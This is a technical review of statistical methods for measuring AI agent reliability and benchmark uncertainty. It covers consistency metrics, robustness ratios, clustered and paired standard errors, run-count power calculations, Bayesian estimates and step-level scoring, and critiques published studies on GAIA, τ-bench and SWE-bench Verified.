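Mustahsan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing, calculation and file handling. They ran 64 trials on each of the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set. On the hardest of the three levels, GPT-4o answered correctly in 6.6% of trials and had an ICC of 0.30, while GPT-5 answered correctly in 44.2% and had an ICC of 0.63. The team concludes that GPT-5 is both more capable and more consistent.

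Their own figures suggest the opposite. The variance within tasks, calculated from the ICC and the reported variance between tasks, is about 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5. GPT-4o's figure is the lowest for either model at any level. GPT-4o failed most of the hard questions nearly every time, so its results hardly varied from trial to trial. Its ICC is low because its success rates also hardly varied from question to question.

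Mustahsan and colleagues note that a low ICC can mean either an inconsistent agent or tasks of similar difficulty. But they also advise developers to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too, and that advice can lead developers to reject a much better agent. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has an ICC of 0, so a developer who followed the advice would keep agent B, which fails half the tasks, instead of switching to the better agent.

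The ICC estimate also depends on the number of trials. With few trials per task, success rates differ partly by chance, and the team's formula treats this chance variation as real differences between tasks. For GPT-4o on the easiest level, the ICC was 0.65 with two trials per question and 0.56 with 64.

### Consistency measured apart from success

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure reliability independently of accuracy. Drawing on safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they divide it into four dimensions:

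- **Consistency** is whether repeated trials go the same way.
- **Robustness** is whether accuracy survives tool faults, new data formats and different wording.
- **Predictability** is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety** is how rarely the agent breaks rules, and how little harm follows when it does.

The preprint dates from February 2026. A later conference version corrects an error in the original calculation of outcome consistency. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The team ran each model five times on the same 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

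Consistency has three parts. For T tasks, with p̂_t as the success rate on task t,

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂_t − 1)².

A task scores 1 if all its trials succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. The four tasks in the invented table score 1, 0.04, 0.36 and 1, for an average of 0.60.

The second part, trajectory consistency, compares the agent's actions in each pair of trials at the same task. It is the average of two measures:

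distributional consistency = 1 − average JSD,

sequence consistency = 1 − average d.

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the proportions of each type of action differ between the two trials, and is 0 when they are identical. d is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose one trial consists of search, open, edit and test, and another of search, edit, open and test. The proportions are identical, so distributional consistency is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two replacements, and each sequence has four actions, so d is 0.5 and sequence consistency is also 0.5.

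The third part is

resource consistency = exp(−average CV),

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of a cost such as time or money divided by its mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean for every kind of cost, the result is e^(−0.5) = 0.61. The overall consistency score is the plain average of the outcome, trajectory and resource parts.

An agent that always fails can get perfect consistency scores. Its success rate is 0 on every task, so its outcome consistency is (0 − 1)² = 1. If it also stops after the same single action every time, at the same cost, its trajectory and resource consistency are 1 as well. In their appendix, Rabanser and colleagues restrict resource consistency to successful trials, which would leave it undefined for this agent, but outcome and trajectory consistency would still be 1.

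Real models show a milder form of the same effect. Some were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions than on its easier ones. Rabanser and colleagues say this is probably because the models regularly failed the harder questions. Outcome consistency and the ICC can therefore rank two models in opposite orders. The table uses results from GAIA's hardest level, and its last two columns are calculated from the published variances.

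| Model | Accuracy | ICC | Variance within tasks | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.044 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.094 | 0.63 |

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a weak system can be reliable. They argue that a user who knows exactly which tasks an agent will fail can plan around them, which is the reason to prefer agent B to agent A. But that argument applies only if the agent succeeds at some tasks, so outcome consistency means little unless accuracy is also reported.

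Their main finding is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy over about two years of model releases. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The models' confidence came to match their average success rate more closely, but outcome consistency stayed low.

Part of this gap follows from the formula. If an agent's success probability on a task rises from 0.1 to 0.9, its outcome consistency stays at 0.64, while its pass^5 rises from 0.001% to 59%. The low scores do show that current models still produce many mixed outcomes, but they are weaker evidence that agents have become no more dependable. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and it fixed the temperature at 0 only for models without a reasoning mode, because providers don't let users set it for the others.

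### Different wording and broken tools

All the measures so far assume that every trial of a task starts under the same conditions. *ReliabilityBench* (January 2026) varies the wording of the tasks and injects faults into the tools. According to *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), the benchmark covers two models and 300 short tasks, with five trials each, and reports results for consistency, robustness and fault tolerance.

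When conditions differ between trials, a failure can come from chance or from the changed conditions. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on a task's original wording and 0.5 on a paraphrase. The probability that it succeeds in both of two trials is 0.81 if both use the original wording and 0.45 if one uses the paraphrase. An evaluator who sees only the 0.45 can't tell whether the agent is erratic or sensitive to wording. Separating the two requires repeated trials under each condition.

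Rabanser and colleagues separate the two by measuring robustness as a ratio. They divide accuracy under the changed conditions by accuracy under the original ones, so a fall from 60% to 48% gives 0.80, and they cap the result at 1. They tested five paraphrases of each task, which GPT-4o wrote to resemble hurried typing. In separate tests, they renamed data fields, changed date formats and made tools fail.

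Most models scored close to 1 for tool faults, while their sensitivity to paraphrases varied widely. The fault test may have been too mild to show differences between them. The software triggers a fault on 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode it retries the call itself up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. An error reaches the agent only if all three retries fail, which happens on 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls.

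### Weights inside a single score

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score as the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Outcome consistency, which measures whether an agent gets the same result on repeated trials, is one of three parts of the consistency score, so it has a weight of 1/9 in the overall score. Predictability has only one part, the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the result (1 or 0). The Brier score therefore has a weight of 1/3, three times that of outcome consistency.

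Two agents with very different weaknesses can also get the same average score. An agent that scores 0.9 for consistency, 0.6 for predictability and 0.9 for robustness averages 0.80, as does one that scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. An unattended payroll system needs the first agent, but the second might suit a team that reviews any work the agent marks as doubtful.

An agent can have perfect overall reliability and still fail almost every task. If it solved one of the study's 165 GAIA questions under all conditions, gave up on the rest in the same way every time, and correctly predicted each result, its overall reliability would be 1 and its accuracy would be 0.6%.

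The team replies that users can change the weights, drop measures that don't suit their purpose and look at each dimension separately. They also leave safety out of the total, because an average can hide a rare disaster. Their safety score has the same weakness, since they calculate it by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. An agent that commits minor violations, with a severity of 0.25, on 10% of tasks therefore scores lower (0.975) than one that does the worst possible damage on 1% of tasks (0.99).

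Reporting the dimensions side by side is better, because readers with different needs can then weigh them differently. Each dimension is itself an average, so some choices remain hidden. A company that has to choose one agent must still trade the dimensions off against each other, but it can do so openly, for example by setting a minimum for each.

### Consistency on longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues also consider task length. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and divided them equally into four groups by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours. They ran ten open models three times per task in each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed trials.

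The paper defines its *reliability decay curve* as pass^k for each group, although the published curves show pass@1. It summarises the decline with the slope of a straight line fitted to the four groups' average partial-credit scores. Across all ten models, those averages were 0.81, 0.66, 0.61 and 0.59, which gives a slope of −0.07 per group.

The paper claims that reliability falls faster than linearly as tasks become more complex. But with the simpler scaffold, average pass@1 was 76.3%, 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1% for the four groups. Most of the drop is between the first and second groups, and pass@1 rises slightly between the third and fourth.

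Khanal and colleagues also compare the results with a baseline in which every step carries the same independent risk of failure. If a long task is equivalent to about four short ones, its success rate should be the short-task rate to the fourth power. They cite Qwen3 30B, which scored 22% against a predicted 33%. The same calculation for all ten models shows that eight scored higher than predicted. DeepSeek V3, for example, scored 85% against a predicted 74%. On the 5-to-30-minute tasks, each treated as two short ones, six models fall below the baseline and four above it. The data show that success rates decline on longer tasks, but not that they generally decline faster than the baseline predicts.

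The paper attributes the supposed extra decline to errors that occur together, but for a fixed error rate per step, such clustering makes the decline smaller. If two steps each fail 10% of the time, both succeed in 81% of trials when the failures are independent and in 90% when they always occur together.

The *variance amplification factor* is the variance of success rates across tasks in the two groups of longer tasks, divided by the variance in the two groups of shorter tasks. The four strongest models had factors of 2.4 to 2.6, and the weakest had 0.26. Khanal and colleagues call a high factor a sign of capability and recommend models that have both a high factor and a high success rate on long tasks.

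The factor adds little information beyond the average success rates. The variance of a single success-or-failure result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and it is largest at p = 0.5. The variance therefore rises when a model's success rate falls from 94% to 83%, but shrinks when the rate falls from 18% to 5%. The last column below shows the ratio of p(1 − p) for the longer and shorter tasks.

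| Model | Success rate, shorter tasks | Success rate, longer tasks | Reported factor | Ratio from success rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral 24B | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

If MiniMax M2.5 had fallen to 60% on the longer tasks instead of 83%, the same calculation would have given it a factor of about 4.2, so a higher factor can mean a worse agent.

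The ranking of the models changed with task length. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, but came fourth on the longest with 66.7%, behind three models at about 80% or more. The effect of task length also varied with the kind of work. From the shortest tasks to the longest, average partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing, where some tasks that take a person most of an hour need only four to eight tool calls.

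## Error bars and the number of trials needed

Each of those success rates comes from 99 tasks with a few trials of each. A different 99 tasks of the same length would have given a different rate, and so would another round of trials on the same tasks. The *standard error* of a score is the typical size of this chance variation. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

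### Two sources of error

Suppose an evaluator draws M tasks at random from a large population of similar tasks and runs n trials of each. The success rate on any one task will differ from the population's pass@1 for two reasons. The task may be easier or harder than average for this agent, and the agent may be lucky or unlucky in its n trials.

As in the intraclass correlation, let σ_b² be the variance between tasks and σ_w² the average variance among trials of the same task, which is the mean of ρ(1 − ρ). Averaging n independent trials divides σ_w² by n. Luck in the trials averages out to zero whatever the task, so the two deviations are uncorrelated and their variances add. Averaging over M independent tasks then divides the sum by M:

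variance of the score = (σ_b² + σ_w²/n)/M.

The standard error is the square root of the variance. Miller (2024) applied this decomposition from the statistics of experiments to language model benchmarks in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and Milletarì and Kundu derive it again for agents.

If success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, σ_b² is 1/12 and σ_w² is 1/6. With 100 tasks, the standard errors in percentage points are:

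| Trials per task | Claim about new tasks | Claim about these 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Unlimited | 2.9 | 0 |

Running five trials instead of one removes almost a third of the error in the middle column. Running more than five removes at most another half a point, because the sample still has only 100 tasks.

The last column leaves out σ_b² because it applies only to claims about this particular benchmark, such as that an agent scores 50% on it. Repeating the benchmark would reuse the same tasks, so each task's success probability would stay the same and only the outcomes of the trials would vary. With enough trials, an evaluator could measure that score as precisely as they liked. A claim about how well the agent repairs software in general needs the middle column, which assumes that the tasks are a random sample of that work. Benchmark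 designers often pick tasks deliberately, and as Milletarì and Kundu point out, more trials cannot correct an unrepresentative mix.

To estimate the error for new tasks, the evaluator can divide the standard deviation of the M tasks' success rates by √M. The result already includes both terms. In the invented table in the first section, the four success rates have a variance of 0.197, so the standard error is √(0.197/4) = 0.22 around a score of 0.45. If the score only needs to describe those four tasks, the standard error is √(0.125/(4 × 5)) = 0.08.

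### Trials are not extra tasks

A common mistake is to pool all the trials and treat them as independent tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 trials on each of 20 tasks, with the tasks' success probabilities drawn evenly from 0 to 1. The average success rate was 0.4825. The standard error is 0.073 when calculated from the task averages, but pooling the 400 trials gives 0.025, which is almost three times too small. Pooling therefore gives a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.53, when the correct interval is 0.34 to 0.63.

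The pooled calculation divides both variances by the total number of trials, nM, when only the trial noise should shrink that way. The pooled standard error therefore keeps shrinking as the evaluator repeats the same 20 tasks, although the repetitions provide no information about other tasks. It is too small for a claim that extends to other tasks, and too large for a claim about these 20 tasks alone, for which the standard error is 0.020.

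### Related tasks

Tasks can also fail to be independent of each other. Some benchmarks ask several questions about one document or set many tasks in one company's database, and an agent that misreads the document or the company's policy may fail the whole group. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for this:

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/M²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

where s_i is the score on task i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks in the same group. If tasks in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

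Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three question benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

If tasks come in groups of equal size g, and the scores of two tasks in the same group have correlation r, the variance of the mean score is about 1 + (g − 1)r times what it would be for unrelated tasks. For 100 tasks in ten groups of ten, with r = 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large, so a standard error of 5.0 points becomes 9.6.

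Thinkingbox has 507 tasks in five fictional organisations. According to Milletarì and Kundu, Qwen3.8-27B had a success rate of 64.0% at the online shop, 53.4% at the hotel group, 47.9% at both the car insurer and the bank, and 45.7% at the consulting firm. If the 507 tasks count as independent, the standard error of the overall score is about 1.6 points. If each organisation counts as a single observation, the standard error is 3.3 points. With only five observations, the 95% interval also needs a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96, so it grows from about ±3 points to about ±9. The wider interval is appropriate for predicting how the agent would do at a sixth organisation.

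### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Most readers want to know which of two agents is better. If the agents attempted different tasks, the variances of their scores add. If they attempted the same ones, the evaluator can subtract one agent's success rate from the other's on each task and calculate the standard error from those differences. Miller calls this a paired analysis. It removes the part of task difficulty that affects both agents equally:

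paired variance = unpaired variance − 2 × Cov(ρ_A, ρ_B)/M,

where Cov is the covariance of the two agents' success probabilities across tasks.

Suppose both agents have success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Each agent's probabilities have a variance of 1/12, so their covariance is 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/24. On 100 tasks with five trials each, pairing the results by task lowers the standard error of the difference from 4.8 percentage points to 3.9. With one trial per task, pairing lowers it only from 7.1 to 6.5, because trial noise is independent between the agents and pairing can't remove it. With unlimited trials, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

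Miller's version of that last calculation contains a slip. He gives the paired variance, before dividing by the number of tasks, as 1/9, but his formula gives 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12. He then uses 1/9 to calculate that a benchmark needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference. With 1/12, the answer is 727.

Pairing greatly reduces the standard error on Thinkingbox. Further training raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate by 9.3 points at the hotel group, 8.6 at the insurer, 8.8 at the consulting firm, 3.9 at the shop and 14.5 at the bank. With the organisations as units, the average gain of 9.0 points has an unpaired standard error of 4.1, and the 95% interval includes zero. With pairing, the standard error is 1.7 and the interval runs from about 4 to 14 points. The training therefore probably helps at other organisations of this kind too.

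Milletarì and Kundu report standard errors of 0.8 to 1.2 points for the five gains. For the hotel group, the trial noise implied by their other figures is 1.1 points, the same as the reported standard error. The reported errors therefore appear to include random variation across trials but not variation from the choice of hotel tasks. The McNemar and Wilcoxon tests that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use are also paired comparisons, and both sources of variation affect their results.

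### Sixty thousand trials on SWE-bench Verified

The size of the trial noise for real agents has to be measured. Bjarnason and colleagues did this on SWE-bench Verified in a February 2026 study that produced 60,000 trajectories. They tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with further training for programming, and the much larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the team's own minimal nano-agent, which none of the models could have been trained on, and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE's developers had used to train their model. The team tested each combination at the temperature the model's developers recommend and at temperature 0, with ten runs of the 500 tasks at each temperature.

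The table gives the average score over ten runs, followed by the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
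| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setting. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. This range widens as the number of runs grows, so the standard deviation is the better figure to apply to other studies.

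If two identical agents' scores each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the middle value in the study, running each agent once will produce a gap of at least 2 points about a third of the time and at least 3 points about a sixth of the time. Many published improvements are no larger than these gaps.

At temperature 0, the standard deviation rose in four of the six settings and stayed the same in the other two. With ten runs per setting, none of the four increases is statistically significant on its own, but the results do not support the idea that temperature 0 makes a single run trustworthy. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

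Miller had already advised against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. Trial noise disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With 100 questions, the error for new questions would be 5.0 points no matter how many trials the evaluator ran.

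Bjarnason and colleagues found that pairs of trials of the same task typically diverge within the first 1% of the trajectory. Setting the temperature to 0 delays the divergence only slightly. For Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, it moved the median point of divergence from token 9 to token 32.

Most of these early splits don't change whether the agent passes. The chance that one of two trials at a task passes and the other fails is 2ρ(1 − ρ), and the variation between runs gives the average of this chance over tasks. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at the recommended temperature, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies that about 22% of pairs end differently. Across all twelve settings, the figure ranges from about 5% to 32%. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, because an early difference has more steps to grow, but they don't compare tasks by length.

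### How many runs a comparison needs

A *power calculation* gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference of a given size. The evaluator chooses how often to accept a false alarm, usually 5% of the time, and how often to catch a real difference, usually 80%. If each agent's score has a standard deviation σ between runs and the true difference is Δ, the number of runs per agent is

n ≥ 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)².

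The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% false alarm rate, and 0.84, for the 80% detection rate. The factor of 2 is there because both scores are noisy.

With σ = 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. On SWE-bench Verified, 36 runs are 18,000 trials per agent. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 8 runs at the smallest standard deviation in the study (0.7 points) and 51 at the largest (1.8 points). At the median noise level, a single run is enough to detect a 10-point gain. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that doing many runs is expensive, especially for academic groups like theirs, but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the long term.

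These numbers cover trial noise only. They answer whether one agent is better than another on these 500 tasks. For a claim about new tasks, Miller's formula for the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect includes both sources of error:

Δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ_wA²/n + σ_wB²/n)/M).

Here ω² is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the agents, and σ_wA² and σ_wB² are their trial variances. Suppose the difference in success probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 across tasks, so ω² is 0.04. With 500 tasks and the trial noise above, the smallest detectable difference is 3.2 points with nine runs, which were supposed to be enough to detect a 2-point difference, and 2.5 points with unlimited runs. Detecting a 2-point gain would take at least 785 tasks, however many runs each task gets.

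The noise may also differ for other agents. The study includes no closed models, and its average scores range from 16% to 64%. On 500 tasks, the score of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can't have a standard deviation above √(0.9 × 0.1/500) = 1.3 points if its trials are independent. A server problem that affects many tasks at once could make the standard deviation larger. Evaluators applying the formula to their own agent should estimate σ from a few of its runs.

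### Error bars for pass^k and false zeros

Pass^k needs its own error bars. Its estimator averages over all groups of k trials, and many of those groups share trials. If two groups of k share r trials, they contain 2k − r different trials between them, which all succeed with probability ρ^(2k−r). Without any overlap, the probability would be ρ^(2k). The variance of the estimate is the difference between the two, averaged over the possible overlaps. Milletarì and Kundu give the exact formula for one task:

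variance = Σ w_r × (ρ^(2k−r) − ρ^(2k)), for r = 1 to k,

where w_r = C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r)/C(n, k) is the chance that two randomly chosen groups share exactly r trials. Replacing ρ with 1 − ρ gives the variance for pass@k.

Take ten trials, k = 2 and ρ = 0.3. Two pairs of trials share one trial with probability 16/45 and both with probability 1/45. The variance is

16/45 × (0.027 − 0.0081) + 1/45 × (0.09 − 0.0081) = 0.0085,

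so the standard error is 0.092. The true pass^2 is 0.09, which means that ten trials at a single task say very little about it.

For a whole benchmark, the evaluator can again divide the standard deviation of the per-task estimates by √M to get the standard error. On Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 solved 241 of the 507 tasks in all 20 trials and GPT-6 Astra solved 231. Each model's pass^20 has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the two scores differ by 2.0 points. In a paired McNemar test, the difference would be significant only if there were at most 26 tasks that one model solved in all 20 trials and the other did not.

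The variance formulas use the true success rate ρ, which the evaluator doesn't know. Evaluators usually substitute the observed rate p̂, so the estimated variance of p̂ is p̂(1 − p̂)/n. This fails for tasks with 0 or n successes, because the estimated variance is then zero. That implies perfect certainty, although a run of identical results can easily be luck.

False zeros matter most in comparisons of single tasks. Suppose one agent fails all 20 trials at a task and another succeeds in 4. Their estimated standard errors are 0 and 0.089, so the 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from 0.02 to 0.38, which excludes zero. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't use estimated standard errors, gives an 11% chance of a result at least this uneven if the agents are equally good. Milletarì and Kundu use intervals based on estimated standard errors to count the individual tasks with significant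 changes after training. They find 164 among the 507, and some of those may be significant only because of a false zero.

False zeros in the estimated variance matter less in a benchmark average. Dividing p̂(1 − p̂) by n − 1 instead of n makes the estimated variance correct on average over many tasks, because overestimates on some tasks balance the zeros on others. But with one trial per task, every p̂ is 0 or 1, so the data contain no information about trial noise.

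### A Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis avoids false zeros by starting from a *prior*, a description of which success probabilities are plausible before any trials. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, a paper that appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After c successes in n trials, the estimate for a task is

m = (c + 1)/(n + 2), with standard deviation √(m(1 − m)/(n + 3)).

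A task with 0 successes in 5 trials gets an estimate of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.12, instead of 0 for both. For the invented table, the average over the four tasks is 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.07. This standard deviation reflects uncertainty about only those four tasks, so it corresponds to the fixed-benchmark error.

The method also works for graded results, such as wrong, partly right and right, once the evaluator assigns each grade a weight. To compare two models, Hariri and colleagues divide the difference between their scores by its standard deviation. They treat the models as tied if this ratio is below 1.645, the threshold for 95% confidence in the order. Elsewhere they advise against declaring a winner while the two models' intervals overlap. With 95% intervals of equal width, that rule is much stricter and requires a ratio of about 2.8.

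One paper tested its scoring method on language models answering questions from four maths competitions, with 80 trials per question. For each measure, it counted the trials needed before the ranking of 11 models matched the final ranking and stayed there. On HMMT 2025, the paper's method took 44 trials on average, and the best version of pass@k took about 70. On BrUMO 2025, the figures were 27 and 49. On AIME 2025, no method settled on that ranking within 80 trials. With 20 models, none of the four competitions produced a stable ranking.

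Stable rankings can take many trials when models have similar success rates. In one simulation, two artificial models had average success probabilities of 0.608 and 0.621 on 30 questions. With 80 trials per question, the method ranked them correctly 84% of the time. Reaching 95% took about 199 trials.

Hariri and colleagues prove that their estimate for a benchmark, (n × average success rate + 1)/(n + 2), always ranks models in the same order as the plain average. Their reference ranking is also the average, taken over all 80 trials. Their comparison with pass@k therefore shows only that the average of a few trials predicts the average of many trials better than pass@k or pass^k does. It can't show which measure is best for someone who wants an agent that succeeds every time. Agents A and B would tie under their estimate however many trials they ran.

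The same Bayesian reasoning could estimate pass^k, but the result would depend heavily on the prior. If an agent succeeds in all 20 trials of a task, a prior that treats every success probability as equally likely gives an estimated pass^20 of 21/41, or about 0.51, whereas the counting formula gives 1.

The prior can also come from data. In another simulation, Hariri and colleagues used results from an older version of a model as the prior for a new one. This improved rankings when the new version had few trials, but using too many old results made the rankings worse once it had more.

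### Models recommended by public institutes

Two public institutes have proposed statistical models that estimate the spread of task difficulty from the benchmark itself. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a hierarchical Bayesian framework from the UK AI Security Institute, designed for evaluations with nested data, such as trials within tasks and tasks within domains, and for cases where testing advanced systems is expensive.

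A hierarchical model pulls each task's estimate towards the average of its group, and it pulls harder when the task has few trials or when the group's tasks are similar. Suppose an agent's success probabilities average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and it succeeds in 3 of 5 trials at one task. The best linear combination of the two sources gives the task's own result a weight of

σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²/n) = 0.01/(0.01 + 0.08/5) = 0.38,

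so the estimate is 0.38 × 0.6 + 0.62 × 0.9 = 0.78. The method of Hariri and colleagues would give 4/7 = 0.57, because it ignores the other tasks.

NIST's 2026 report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues) recommends generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, each trial's log-odds of success, log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a bell curve whose width the model estimates. The fitted model estimates each task's difficulty and separates the variance between tasks from the variance within them. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST faults common practice for hidden assumptions, confusion between different measures of performance, and poor estimates of uncertainty.

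NIST has also drafted AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers urged NIST to consider their findings on agent reliability.

Hierarchical models use limited data more efficiently than a simple average, but they add assumptions. For example, a model that assumes task difficulty follows a bell curve fits badly if an agent solves half the tasks every time and never solves the rest. A simple average with a clustered standard error doesn't need that assumption, and it is usually good enough with several hundred tasks in many independent groups. A hierarchical model is more useful when groups contain few tasks or when the evaluator wants estimates for individual tasks.

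### More tasks or more trials

Suppose an evaluator can afford 500 trials and has plenty of tasks to choose from. If the success probabilities are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Tasks × trials | Pass@1 on new tasks | Pass@1 on the chosen tasks | Pass^5 on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 1 | 2.2 | 1.8 | cannot be estimated |
| 250 × 2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | cannot be estimated |
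| 100 × 5 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 50 × 10 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 25 × 20 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 5.5 |

For pass@1 on new tasks, one trial on each of 500 tasks gives the most precise estimate. Every row of the table has the same total number of trials, so the trial noise is the same, and only adding tasks reduces the rest of the error. Running two trials per task on fewer tasks lowers precision only slightly, and it lets the evaluator estimate the trial noise σ_w² as half the share of tasks on which the two trials disagree. Estimating pass^5 requires at least five trials per task, and the design with exactly five is the most precise in the table.

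The answer changes when tasks are expensive to create. If a new task costs a and a trial costs b, the best number of trials per task for pass@1 is

n = √((σ_w²/σ_b²) × (a/b)).

Suppose writing and checking a task costs $200, a trial costs $4, and the budget is $24,000. Here σ_w²/σ_b² is 2 and a/b is 50, so n is 10. The budget pays for 100 tasks with ten trials each, and the standard error for new tasks is 3.2 points. For the same money, 117 tasks with one trial each give a standard error of 4.6 points, and 60 tasks with 50 trials each give 3.8.

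## From steps to a score for the whole task

The calculations so far take each trial's result as given, usually as a 0 or a 1. Evaluators use several rules to get that result from the steps of a long task.

### Five scores for one trajectory

Suppose an agent has to set up a new employee in a company's systems, which takes ten steps. It makes three mistakes and corrects one of them. An evaluator gives each result a weight based on how much they think it matters, and the weights add up to 20.

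| Step | What happened | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Create the staff record | Correct | 1 |
| 2. Assign a manager | Correct | 1 |
| 3. Open an email account | Misspelt the name, then fixed it at step 7 | 2 |
| 4. Add the employee to payroll | Correct | 3 |
| 5. Enter the salary | Correct | 3 |
| 6. Order a laptop | Wrong model | 4 |
| 7. Check the record against the contract | Correct | 1 |
| 8. Grant building access | Correct | 3 |
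| 9. Book an induction | Correct | 1 |
| 10. Send a welcome message | Wrong start date | 1 |

Five common rules give this trajectory five different scores:

| Rule | How it applies here | Score |
|---|---|---|
| End state | The employee can log in, enter the building and receive the right salary | 1 |
| Every step right | Steps 3, 6 and 10 were wrong at the first attempt | 0 |
| Share of checkpoints | 8 of 10 results are right at the end | 0.80 |
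| Weighted partial credit | 15 of 20 points | 0.75 |
| Furthest step reached | Step 9 is the last correct one | 0.90 |

The end-state score depends on what the grader inspects. In OSWorld, a script examines the final state of a virtual computer, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). If such a script had also checked the laptop and the welcome message, the employee task would have scored 0. The script still would not have detected the misspelt name, because the agent fixed it before the end.

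A stricter version of the furthest-step rule stops counting at the first error. Here that gives two steps out of ten, or 0.20. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) grades individual changes on the screen instead of scoring the whole task.

### The product rule

Requiring every step to be right becomes very demanding as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it gets the first two right with probability p × p, and all n with probability

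success over n steps = p^n.

This is the formula for pass^k with steps in place of trials. To find the length at which success falls to a level s, set p^n = s and take logarithms of both sides. That gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so

n = ln(s)/ln(p).

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula by assuming that step accuracy is constant, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that the agent never recovers from an error, so a single wrong step fails the task.

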